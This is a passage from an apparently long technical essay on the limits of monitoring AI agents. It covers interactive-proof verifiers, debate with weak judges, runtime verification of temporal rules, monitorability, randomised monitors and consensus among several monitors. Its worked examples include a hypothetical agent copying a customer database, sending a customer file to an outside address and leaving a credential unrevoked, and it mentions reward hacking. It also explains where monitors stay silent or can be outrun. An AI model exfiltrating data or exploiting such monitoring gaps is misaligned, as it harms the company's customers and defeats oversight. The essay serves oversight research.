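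The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle questions at every size. The computations had a median robustness ε of about 0.31, so bringing (1 − ε)ᵗ down to the required level takes a t of about 77, regardless of the number of selections. At the largest size, the verifier needed about 840,000 times fewer questions than a direct calculation.

The savings in time were much smaller. With 256 selections, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as a direct calculation. It became faster only at about seven million selections, and at 67 million it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct calculation at the larger sizes. These comparisons favor direct calculation because the classifier's answers were already in a table and took almost no time to look up. If each answer needed a large model or a person, the verifier would become faster at far fewer selections.

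Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They chose images for which the computation was robust, and they did not count the overhead of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state before each question. They also note that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many selections as it checked in the protocol. A prover is needed when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

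Rewinding shows how a model would have answered other questions. In the formal definition, the prover is a function that turns a sequence of messages into a reply, and the verifier may try any sequence. An overseer could similarly restore the state of the agent that has copied a customer database at step 50, ask where the copy is going, and let the agent continue in a simulation under several different instructions. This might reveal a good deal about the agent's plans. But step 51 of the real run also depends on what the user writes next and how the company's servers respond. No saved state contains these future events, so the overseer has to guess which simulation will match the real run. Restoring the agent's state also doesn't bring back a file that it has already sent.

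### A person as the verifier

In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, human judgments define the right answer and a program does the checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a person in the verifier's place and allow for that person's mistakes. The claim under review stays fixed throughout. In each round, the reviewer challenges the language model, for example by questioning a premise, proposing a counterexample or asking for a test to run. The model supplies the details and the reviewer checks them. The review can then go one of four ways:

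- If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim at once.
- If it passes and the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, the reviewer accepts.
- If it passes but the evidence is still below the threshold, the reviewer issues another challenge.
- If the budget of rounds runs out first, the reviewer rejects.

A passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. If the schedule is faulty, checking one requirement at random exposes the fault with probability at least 1/J. Asking the model to clarify something may help the reviewer choose the next check, but it adds no evidence.

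Suppose each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, as Freivalds' does, and the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 0.52. If a claim must pass five checks, the reviewer accepts a false one at most 3.8% of the time. A true claim passes all five at least 90% of the time, provided that the model always answers adequately. Requiring ten passes lowers the limit for false claims to about 0.14%, but it also lowers the minimum for true claims to about 82%, because each extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Longer reviews also tire people and leave less effort for each check.

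Smaller checks can still justify the extra rounds. Zhang and colleagues calculate, using assumed difficulty levels, that five random checks of a matrix product meet their error targets, while multiplying the matrices by hand with the same total effort does not. The human experiments they cite, from 2020, are less encouraging. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

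A failed check is evidence against the claim, but running out of rounds may mean only that the reviewer was slow or the threshold was high. Rejecting the claim by default when rounds run out protects against accepting false claims, but an overseer who treated every such rejection as proof of a violation would raise false alarms. Recording these rejections as abstentions would be more accurate.

The paper's own tests used a second language model as the verifier, with no human participants, on two sets of difficult exam questions. Answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences.

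### Debates cut off after the opening

In the theory of debate, the back-and-forth helps the judge because every round narrows the dispute. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much later rounds contribute when language models debate in ordinary prose. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks, whose answers were checked with hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

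There were four formats. In a full debate, the judge read the answer, the critic's opening and the later speeches from both sides. In an opening-only debate, the judge read only the answer and the critic's opening. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, and in opening-only consultancy, the judge saw only the answer.

The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct answers and a score for identifying incorrect ones. Each score is high only if the judge finds most answers of that kind and is usually right when it applies that label. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, from adding a critic.

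| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate compared with consultancy | Opening-only debate compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

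The gains are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. For the three pairs with significant gains, later rebuttals added no measurable benefit, and the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 83.3% for full debates and 84.6% for opening-only debates, a difference within the margin of error.

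In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the same work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case that shows why one speech can be enough. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. It rejected a request only when s was less than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge checked the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, and the judge confirmed that the request is impossible with n = 3 and s = 3, because the sum must be at least 5. The critic's first speech had reduced the dispute to one small calculation, so a rebuttal could add little.

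In another case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that included a special case the program didn't contain, and then dismissed the objection. Such failures were typical of the pairs that did not benefit. When gpt-oss-20B reached correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In both pairs that did not benefit, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong.

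The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model cut the advantage of full debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt cut the advantage to 7.3 points. The explanation based on the critic's advantage is still a hypothesis, since only five pairs of models were tested.

Rebuttals may matter more in training, which these experiments did not cover. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts on their debates. When the experimenters weakened the judge, letting the first debater reply in a second turn raised accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge had reached with one turn per debater. The opening-only results are also weak evidence about the halving procedure in the sum of eight numbers,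 because debaters writing free-form rebuttals don't have to commit to partial results and each task in these experiments was short enough for the judge to read in full.

### Evidence that no debater has

A debater can give the judge evidence the judge lacked. Elasky and colleagues review earlier experiments in which judges answered questions about a passage they could not see. Debate beat consultancy in these experiments because the debaters brought evidence from the passage. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the passage themselves, so some of the benefit of debate came from finding existing evidence rather than checking it better.

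The final check must also be reliable. Elasky and colleagues had earlier tried debate on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. They traced this to faults in the benchmark, such as tests that contradicted the task description. Debaters could therefore argue correctly from the description for an answer that failed the tests. A later review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks.

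Debate and interactive proofs can let a judge check a huge record with little work, and a good critic can help a judge with work that the judge would otherwise misunderstand. They can't supply evidence that nobody has. If the eighth number in the list had never been recorded, A could say 5, B could say 4, and the judge would have nothing to look up. In the database case, an honest debater at step 50 could say only that the copy might still go to either place, and a judge who has to answer at that point should abstain.

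## Rules about sequences of events

In the database case, the rule determines how long the judge has to abstain. If the rule forbids sending data outside the company, the judge can find a violation as soon as the agent sends data to an outside address at step 51. If the rule only requires the agent to delete its copy eventually, the judge could wait forever, because the agent could still delete the copy at the next step, however many have passed.

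Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, checks running systems against formal rules about the order and timing of events. Its monitors follow a single run and don't need a model of the system, so the theory also applies to AI agents. The theory usually assumes that the monitor receives every relevant event, so logs with missing records are a separate problem.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, allow a monitor three verdicts on a prefix, an idea they first proposed in *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006):

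- "Satisfied" means that every completion of the prefix satisfies the rule.
- "Violated" means that every completion violates the rule.
- "Inconclusive" means that some completions satisfy the rule and others violate it.

They write rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. In LTL, G means "always from now on", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". Suppose a company has four rules for its coding agent:

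- Never send data outside the company: G ¬send
- Eventually run the tests: F test
- Revoke every temporary credential eventually: G (create → F revoke)
- Revoke every temporary credential within ten steps: G (create → F≤10 revoke)

The two revocation rules need one such formula for each credential. "Within ten steps" means the revocation must be one of the ten steps after the creation. The table gives the verdicts for one run. Until the last row, the monitor can't determine how many more steps the agent will take.

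| Step | Event | Never send data outside | Eventually run the tests | Revoke eventually | Revoke within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the billing code | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Creates credential A | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Edits the code | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
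| 4 | Runs the tests | Inconclusive | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 5 | Revokes A | Inconclusive | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 6 | Creates credential B | Inconclusive | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 7–15 | Edits the code at each step | Inconclusive | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 16 | Edits the code again | Inconclusive | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Violated |
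| 17 | Sends a customer file to an outside address | Violated | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Violated |
| 18 | Revokes B | Violated | Satisfied | Inconclusive | Violated |
| End | The run is over | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

The verdict on the tests stays "satisfied" after step 4, even though the agent then edits the code ten more times and never tests the new version. A final verdict applies only to the rule as written. The company may want a test after every edit, but the rule "every edit is eventually followed by a test" has the same form as the eventual-revocation rule, and its verdict would stay inconclusive until the end of the run.

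To compute the verdicts, Bauer and colleagues turn each rule into two automata, simple machines that read one event at a time. The first accepts runs that satisfy the rule, and the second accepts runs that violate it. The monitor feeds every event to both and tracks whether each could still accept some completion of the run. The verdict is "violated" once the first can accept no completion, and "satisfied" once the second can accept none, as happens with the tests rule at step 4. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. But for 54 formulas from a public collection of engineering specifications, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

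### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is bad if every completion violates the rule and good if every completion satisfies it. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced these terms in 2001. A final verdict must be correct for every completion, so a monitor can give one for good and bad prefixes but no others. A bad prefix stays bad when events are added, because every completion of the longer prefix is also a completion of the shorter one. Good prefixes stay good for the same reason, so a monitor can stop once it reaches "satisfied" or "violated".

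A monitor can still give useful information while the verdict is inconclusive. In the example, it could show whether any credential is live. That answer would change at steps 2, 5, 6 and 18, so it is at most a provisional verdict. Bauer and colleagues consider it misleading to use only "true" and "false" for prefixes, because an observer also needs to know whether the answer can still change.

Two definitions from Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's work in the 1980s help explain why the columns differ. A rule is a safety rule if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, so each violation becomes certain at a specific step. The ban on sending data outside and the ten-step rule are safety rules. A liveness rule has no bad prefixes, because some continuation would satisfy it whatever has happened so far. The tests rule and the eventual-revocation rule are liveness rules. Alpern and Schneider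 proved that every rule is a combination of a safety rule and a liveness rule.

Some liveness rules, such as the tests rule, have good prefixes. The eventual-revocation rule has none, because the agent can always create another credential and leave it live. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation of it is good or bad. For eventual revocation, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one.

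Such rules are common. For 43 of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the public collection (44 by a second count in the same article), the monitor could only ever return "inconclusive".

A prefix can also become ugly during a run. Suppose an agent that begins with a deletion must keep making backups forever. If the agent begins with anything else, the verdict is "satisfied" at once. If it begins with a deletion, no finite record can settle the verdict, because the rule then requires an endless series of backups. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses a more elaborate rule of this kind to show when an operator can switch off a monitor to save computing time. An overseer who sees that a prefix has become ugly should stop waiting for a verdict and consider changing the rule.

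### Deadlines and known endings

With a deadline of ten steps after a credential's creation, the revocation rule has bad prefixes. Credential B, created at step 6, is still live after step 16, so the violation is final even though the agent revokes it at step 18. The deadline doesn't create any good prefixes, because the agent could always create another credential and fail to revoke it in time. For a verdict of "satisfied" during the run, the rule must also cover a limited period. If it applies only to credentials created in the first 100 steps, the verdict is final by step 110.

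The deadline's unit also matters. If an agent creates a credential and then stops acting without closing its run, a ten-step deadline never passes, but a ten-minute deadline does if the monitor has a clock.

When the run ends, the only remaining completion is the record itself, so all four rules have definite verdicts in the last row. A rule with a deadline must still specify what happens if the run ends while the deadline is open. For example, if the run had ended at step 10, credential B would have been live for only four steps. A credential may also stay live after the run ends, and another program might revoke it later, so the end of the run settles the eventual-revocation rule only if that rule requires revocation before the run ends.

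A monitor that knows when a run will end can sometimes reach a final verdict earlier. Suppose the agent must revoke every credential before the run ends, the operator stops every run after 20 steps, and the agent can revoke only one credential per step. If three credentials are still live after step 18, the agent can't revoke them all in time, so the monitor can report a violation two steps before the end.

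Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) build this kind of knowledge into runtime verification. They point out that engineers almost always know something about the system, for example from their design models. The monitor can use this knowledge to exclude some completions. If the credential service is supposed to revoke every credential automatically after an hour, the monitor can conclude from the start that the eventual-revocation rule holds. But if the service fails to revoke one, that final verdict will be wrong, even though the monitor read every event correctly.

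### When is a rule monitorable?

Researchers disagree about what makes a rule monitorable. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed in 2006 that a rule is monitorable after a prefix if some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues require this after every prefix, so under their definition a monitorable rule has no ugly prefixes. Every safety rule qualifies, as do the tests rule and some rules that combine safety and liveness. But their definition guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, and the agent may never do anything that triggers one.

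*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of monitorability, which it traces to Schneider. The definition requires a sound monitor that eventually reports every violating run, or one that eventually reports every satisfying run.

The company could combine two of its rules into one: never send data outside, and eventually run the tests. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* discusses a rule of the same form, which is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under Schneider's. A verdict is always possible because the agent could send data outside at the next step. But an endless run with neither a transfer nor a test violates the combined rule without ever triggering a verdict. An endless run that satisfies the rule never triggers one either, so the lack of a verdict doesn't show whether the run satisfies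 the rule. Checking the two rules separately is better because the monitor can then at least confirm that the agent has run the tests.

For an overseer who will treat silence as good news, the stricter definition is the safer one. Amara and colleagues give a way to check whether a rule with time limits meets it. Their test covers metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL. For rules built from "always" and "eventually", it works as follows:

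1. Rewrite the rule so that "not always" becomes "eventually not" and "not eventually" becomes "always not".
2. Ignore every "always" and "eventually" that has a finite time limit.
3. If only "eventually" remains, a monitor can detect every satisfying run. If only "always" remains, it can detect every violating run. If neither remains, it can detect both.

If both remain, the test gives no guarantee. It doesn't matter how deeply the operators are nested.

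Adding one deadline is therefore not always enough. Suppose a rule requires the agent to log each new credential within ten minutes and then eventually revoke it. If the agent misses the logging deadline, the monitor gives the verdict "violated". But if the agent logs a credential on time and never revokes it, the run violates the rule and the monitor never reports it. Amara and colleagues analyse a formula of this form. It is not monitorable by their definition, but it is monitorable by that of Grosen and colleagues, who extended Pnueli and Zaks' idea to timed rules in 2025.

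The newer results also show that a monitor can't always give its verdict as early as possible, because it would have to detect before the first event any rule that every run satisfies. No algorithm can do this for all rules in metric temporal logic. The monitors that Amara and colleagues construct may therefore give a verdict later than the evidence would allow, but they still give one eventually for the rules that pass the test.

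### Monitors that toss coins

A monitor with little memory can't store a long history. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan examine whether coin tosses can make up for this. Their monitors have a fixed number of internal states, including an alarm state that they never leave once they enter it.

If the monitor must never raise a false alarm but may miss some violations, tossing coins doesn't let it check any more rules. It can check exactly the safety rules that a monitor with finite memory could check without coin tosses or errors.

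Coins do extend the range if false alarms are acceptable and the monitor must catch every violating run with probability 1. Take the rule that an agent must eventually stop retrying a blocked request. Every prefix is ugly, because a run violates the rule only if the retries never stop. In a construction that Chadha and colleagues use for such rules, the monitor tosses a fair coin at each retry and raises an alarm on heads. If the retries go on forever, the probability that the coin never lands heads is zero. If the agent stops after k retries, the probability of a false alarm is

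1 − (1/2)ᵏ,

which is 50% for one retry, 87.5% for three and 99.9% for ten.

If the coin lands heads only 1% of the time, the false-alarm rate for ten retries falls to 9.6%. For 100 retries, it is still 63%, and the monitor now needs 100 retries on average to catch an endless loop. An acceptable run may contain any finite number of retries, so no choice of coin keeps the rate below a fixed limit. The alarm is not a sound verdict, because the agent might have stopped after the next attempt.

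If the monitor may make both kinds of error, coin tosses can replace some of its memory. Chadha and colleagues describe a three-state monitor that reads a stream of binary digits and tosses a fair coin at each one. On heads it continues to the next digit. On tails it decides, raising an alarm if the current digit is 1 and accepting the stream if it is 0. The digit in position j decides the outcome with probability 1/2ʲ, so the probability of an alarm equals the value of the stream as a binary fraction. For example, the stream 1010000… stands for 1/2 + 1/8, so the monitor raises an alarm on it 62.5% of the time.

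Suppose a rule forbids streams whose value is above 1/√2, about 0.707. A monitor with finite memory and no coin flips can't check this rule, because the digits of 1/√2 never settle into a repeating pattern. The three-state monitor raises an alarm on forbidden streams more than 70.7% of the time and on permitted streams at most 70.7% of the time. This separates the two groups mathematically, but a single alarm is very weak evidence because streams just above and just below the limit trigger it almost equally often.

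The advantage disappears if the alarm probabilities of acceptable and violating runs must stay a fixed distance from the threshold between them. Chadha and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, a finite-memory monitor that flips coins can again check only the rules it could check without coins. Monitors with two-sided errors are also hard to inspect, because no algorithm can determine in general whether such a monitor accepts any run.

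### Rules that compare runs

Each rule so far is either true or false of a single run, but some important rules are not. Suppose an agent can read a confidential file about a merger, and its advice to the trading desk must not depend on the file. Computer security researchers call this requirement noninterference. In one run, the merger will go ahead according to the file, and the agent advises the desk to sell.

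One agent might give this advice whatever the file says, while another gives it only when the merger is going ahead. Both can produce the same transcript in this run. Even with the complete transcript, an overseer can't tell whether the advice depends on the file, so waiting for the run to end or setting a deadline doesn't help.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call rules about sets of runs hyperproperties. Noninterference is one, and two finite runs can be enough to prove a violation of it. The overseer changes the file, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the advice changes. Saving and restoring the agent's state, as in the rewinding protocol, makes this comparison easier. But if a language model's output is partly random, its advice may differ even when the file is the same. The overseer must then either use the same random choices in every run or compare how often each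 answer occurs over many runs.

If the advice stays the same when the file changes, the rule remains unsettled, because another version of the file might still change the advice. With 1,000 possible versions, proving by testing that the advice doesn't depend on the file takes 1,000 runs, even if the rest of the input is fixed and the agent makes no random choices.

Better records offer a partial alternative. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes one agent that reads confidential documents in a deal room and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Both are allowed to do this, so a list of their actions doesn't show whether confidential information passed between them. If the record also labels the confidential data and tracks which data went into each message, the company can replace noninterference with a rule against labelled data reaching the desk, which a monitor can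 check on a single run. But the tracking covers only the channels it was set up to cover. It can lose track of data inside a model's internal state, in a summary that drops its sources, or when an employee reads the information on one screen and types it into another.

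## Several monitors that must reach one decision

A company may split a large job among agents on several machines, each with a monitor that observes only the events on that machine. Suppose five such monitors must decide together whether the job continues or stops. Neither decision can be undone, because stopping discards the work and continuing releases a payment. Even if each monitor reads its own part of the record perfectly, they must still agree on one answer by exchanging messages, which can arrive late.

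Computer scientists call this problem consensus. Each participant starts with a vote, here "stop" or "continue", and a consensus protocol has three requirements:

- Agreement: no two monitors decide differently.
- Validity: if all the monitors start with the same vote, that vote is the decision.
- Termination: every monitor that doesn't crash eventually decides.

The classic papers on consensus concern computers in general. The AI monitors in these examples are an application that their authors did not make.

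### Slow or crashed?

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol, meaning one without random choices, can meet all three requirements if messages may take any length of time and even one participant may crash. This is because the other monitors cannot tell a slow monitor from a crashed one. They would wait forever for a crashed monitor, but if they go ahead without a slow one, it may reach a different decision.

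The proof calls the outcome open if both decisions are still possible, depending on which messages arrive first. It has three steps:

1. Some set of starting votes leaves the outcome open. Line up sets of votes from all "stop" to all "continue", changing one monitor's vote at a time. By validity, the two ends have opposite outcomes. If the votes alone always fixed the outcome, two neighbouring sets would also have opposite outcomes, although they differ in only one monitor's vote. But if that monitor crashes before it sends anything, the others can't tell the two sets apart and must decide the same way in both.
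2. An open outcome can stay open while any given message m arrives. Suppose instead that m always settled the outcome. There would then be a point at which delivering m leads to "stop", but delivering some other message first and then m leads to "continue". If the two messages go to different monitors, their order makes no difference, which is a contradiction. If they go to the same monitor, it could crash at that point. The others would have to decide without knowing what it had read, and their decision would be wrong in one of the two cases.
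3. Repeating the second step for every message in turn produces an endless run in which every message arrives, no monitor crashes and nobody decides.

The possibility of a crash is therefore enough to rule out a guarantee that the monitors will agree on a decision. A protocol can still ensure that they never disagree, and that they reach a decision whenever delays stay reasonable. But they may go without a decision for a while, so the company needs to choose in advance whether to keep the job on hold until they reach one.

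### Ben-Or's coin tosses

Michael Ben-Or responded to an early version of this result in 1983 with a protocol that uses coin tosses. It works as long as fewer than half the participants can crash. With five monitors, of which at most two can crash, each round has these steps:

1. Each monitor sends its current vote to all five, including itself, and waits for three votes. It can't safely wait for a fourth, because two monitors may have crashed.
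2. If the three votes are the same, the monitor sends everyone a proposal for that decision. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
3. Each monitor waits for three proposals. If all three name the same decision, it decides. If only one or two name a decision, it adopts that decision as its vote for the next round. If all three are blank, it tosses a fair coin to choose its next vote.

A monitor that has decided takes part in one more round so that the others can finish.

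Two monitors can't propose different decisions in the same round, because each proposal needs votes from three of the five monitors and each monitor votes only once. If one monitor receives three proposals to stop, at most two monitors sent anything else, so every other monitor that collects three proposals receives at least one to stop. All the remaining monitors then vote "stop" in the next round and decide to stop.

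Suppose one monitor has crashed and the other four are split two against two. No monitor can receive three equal votes, so every proposal is blank and all four monitors toss coins. The coins all match with probability 2/16, or 1/8, and if they do, the group decides in the next round. In later rounds, some monitors may adopt a proposal instead of tossing. At most three others then toss, and the chance that their coins all match the adopted vote is again at least 1/8. The chance that 35 rounds pass without a match is therefore at most (7/8)³⁵, which is below 1%. This chance approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, which is what it means for the protocol to terminate with probability 1. An endless run is still possible in principle, but only if the coins never match.

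This calculation assumes that message delays don't depend on the coin tosses. In 2012, Marcos Aguilera and Sam Toueg proved that the protocol terminates with probability 1 even against an adversary that sees each toss before choosing the delays. But the protocol can be slow in large groups. If 20 monitors each toss a coin, the chance that all the coins match is about one in 524,000. Michael Rabin's solution, also from 1983, is a coin whose result all participants share.

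Language models shouldn't make up the coin tosses themselves. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes models that had to randomly select a small share of requests for review. Of 1,008 new requests, one model, Sol, selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% of the range and none of the others. A coin computed from an identifier makes Ben-Or's protocol deterministic, so the impossibility result applies again. Telling the models not to use any field of the request didn't help, because they then selected nothing. But when each request came with a random number, four models followed it in 383 of 384 answers. The monitors' operator could therefore have ordinary software toss the coins and give the monitors the results.

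A perfect coin gets the monitors to agree, but they may agree on the wrong decision. If two monitors saw an agent steal a database and three saw nothing unusual, validity allows either outcome, and the protocol may well end in "continue". A monitor that can prove a violation should therefore send the others its evidence as well as its vote.

### Two silent pairs

Now take four monitors, any two of which may crash. P and Q have voted "stop", and R and S have voted "continue".

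If R and S crash at the start, P and Q have to decide alone. They can't rule out that R and S also voted "stop", in which case validity requires P and Q to decide "stop". P and Q must therefore decide "stop" if they hear nothing from R and S. By the same reasoning, R and S must decide "continue" if they hear nothing from P and Q.

Suppose no monitor has crashed but messages between the pairs are slow. Each pair sees exactly what it would see if the other pair had crashed, so P and Q stop the job while R and S approve it.

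Random choice can't prevent this. If the protocol terminates with probability 1, there is some period, say an hour, within which each pair would decide on its own with probability at least 99%. If messages between the pairs take longer than an hour, the two pairs reach opposite decisions with probability at least 98%. Coin tosses can affect how long a pair takes but not its answer, which validity determines. Sharing a coin in advance doesn't help, for the same reason. Gabriel Bracha and Sam Toueg proved more generally in 1985 that no consensus protocol, randomised or not, can tolerate crashes by half of its participants.

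In the two-against-two tie among five monitors, the two sides could still exchange messages. Either decision was acceptable, so the monitors only needed to settle on one, which they could do by tossing coins. In the case of the silent pairs, neither pair knows what the other is deciding, and a coin toss on one side doesn't give the other that information. The monitor that had to guess where a copied database would go had the same problem.

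The company has to give something up to avoid opposite decisions. It could plan for only one crash among the four monitors, so that no monitor decides without hearing from a majority. The two pairs would stay undecided until they were back in contact, and the job would have to wait. It could instead stop every job regardless of the votes, which guarantees agreement but makes the monitors pointless.

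A third option is to let one monitor decide for everyone. No other monitor can then contradict it, but if it crashes, the group gets no decision. The deciding monitor may also lack evidence that the others have. Kekatos and colleagues similarly distinguish the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson result, which concerns participants that have to agree, from their own result about a single verifier, whose decision depends on evidence that an adversary can suppress.

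### Counting irrevocable choices

A group decision can involve more than one irrevocable choice. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives a way to count them. A history is the set of events so far, together with their causal order. Some events, such as an arriving message, come from the environment, and others are commitments, which the system chooses. Each history has a set of admissible outcomes. Events from the environment can add outcomes to this set or remove them, but a commitment can only remove outcomes or prevent them from being added, and its effect is permanent. The decision is complete when one outcome remains.

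Commitments can share a layer if their order doesn't matter and they are safe to make together. The determination depth of a task is the smallest number of successive layers that is enough in the worst case.

Hellerstein's first example is a server that collects proposals and picks one on behalf of a whole system. Applied to AI monitors, it might work like this:

| Event | Kind | Admissible outcomes afterward |
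|---|---|---|
| A monitor proposes "stop" | Environment | Stop |
| Another monitor proposes "continue" | Environment | Stop, continue |
| The server closes the proposals | Commitment | Stop, continue |
| A third monitor proposes "ask a person" | Environment | Stop, continue |
| The server draws "stop" | Commitment | Stop |

When the server closes the list, the proposals already on it stay, but the third monitor's can no longer be added. The server has to close the list before drawing a winner, because until then candidates can still be added. The determination depth is therefore two. The server can draw the winner by lot, but it can't use a lottery to find out whether an important proposal is still on its way when it closes the list.

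The problem is harder if one monitor closes the proposals and another draws the winner. Hellerstein proves that when one participant's commitment depends on another's, and news of that other commitment may be delayed indefinitely, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a valid result. The proof assumes that the order of commitments within a layer never matters. His framework doesn't cover crashes or randomised protocols, so it complements the older results on consensus without replacing them. It also assumes that nobody can reverse a commitment, which excludes provisional verdicts.

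The second example starts with three admissible outcomes, a, b and c, one of which the environment may withdraw. Suppose the monitors must return an agent to one of three saved states, one of which may be corrupted. They can safely rule out a, because at least one of b and c will be usable. But if they rule out both a and b, they have no usable state if c is corrupted. Ruling out any other pair carries the same risk. The monitors therefore have to rule out one state, wait to see whether either of the others is corrupted, and then choose between them if both are usable.

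More computing power doesn't remove the wait. Hellerstein proves, again for commitments whose order never matters, that the number of layers stays the same even with an oracle that has access to the entire history and can compute anything from it. The oracle doesn't help because the history doesn't yet show which saved state will fail.

Hellerstein's later work is about databases and distributed systems, not AI oversight, but some of it is relevant here. In *Determination Provenance*, Hellerstein (2026) examines a completed decision to find which results depended on the commitments. In his example, several database transactions run at the same time as a query. He calls one value robust because it appears in the query's result whatever the order of the transactions, and another contingent because it appears only if the query runs between the value's insertion and deletion. An auditor could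 apply the same distinction to a group of monitors. A decision to stop is robust if the group would have stopped whichever reports arrived first, and contingent if it depended on one report arriving just before the deadline.

### Answers that leave room for later evidence

Closing the list of proposals excludes later input, which is risky when that input might be evidence. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, gives a criterion for when a system can issue outputs without doing so. (CALM stands for "Consistency As Lifted Monotonicity".)

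The paper's running example is an election with three voters and two candidates, a and b. The result is the candidate with a majority of the three possible votes, or "no majority yet". Whether the registrar can announce a result before all the ballots are in depends on how people will use the announcement.

| Ballots received | Result so far | Safe if a later result may add to it? | Safe if every announcement is final? |
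|---|---|---|---|
| a | No majority yet | Yes | No |
| a, b | No majority yet | Yes | No |
| a, a | a wins | Yes | Yes |
| a, b, a | a wins | Yes | Yes |

If two ballots are for a, the third can't change the winner. If the first two ballots are split, "no majority yet" is safe as an interim result. It is safe as a final result only if the registrar closes the polls, because otherwise the third ballot would contradict it.

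When each input has exactly one correct output f, the criterion is that

i ≤ j implies f(i) ≤ f(j).

Here i ≤ j means that input j contains everything in i and possibly more, and f(i) ≤ f(j) means that the later output keeps every claim made by the earlier one. If f(i) ≤ f(j) whenever i ≤ j, the system never has to rule out later input. Otherwise, it can issue some outputs only by committing to exclude later inputs. When every output must be final, the later output has to be identical to the earlier one, so an output is safe only if no further input would change it, which is also the condition for a final verdict on a prefix.

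Some tasks allow several outputs for the same input. The general criterion, lifted monotonicity, requires that whenever input j extends input i, any finite set of outputs permitted at i has a common extension among the outputs permitted at j. Hellerstein proves that a system's possible runs can always be reconciled if and only if this criterion holds. Consensus with mixed votes fails it even before any new input arrives, because "stop" and "continue" are both permitted and no single decision extends both.

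The criterion suggests a division of labour for AI monitors, although Hellerstein doesn't draw this conclusion. If a rule forbids agents from sending data outside the company, any monitor can report a proven transfer immediately, without a vote, because later evidence can't undo it. The monitors can reach a final verdict of "no transfer occurred" only after someone closes the record on every machine. If the company releases a payment on the basis of "no transfer found so far", it is in effect treating the record as closed while the monitors are still receiving evidence.

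Limits on the input can make an early answer safe. The paper describes a test of whether a counter has reached 10. A final "no" is normally unsafe, because the counter may keep rising, but it is safe from the start if the counter can't go above 9. As with the service that revokes credentials automatically, the answer is reliable only if the limit holds.

Hellerstein also applies the criterion to networks that have split into groups unable to communicate. The groups can keep issuing all their permitted outputs and be guaranteed to reconcile them later only if those outputs always have a common extension. The two silent pairs could each go on recording what they saw, because their records can be merged afterward, but they couldn't both go on making final decisions about the same job.

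### More than two opinions

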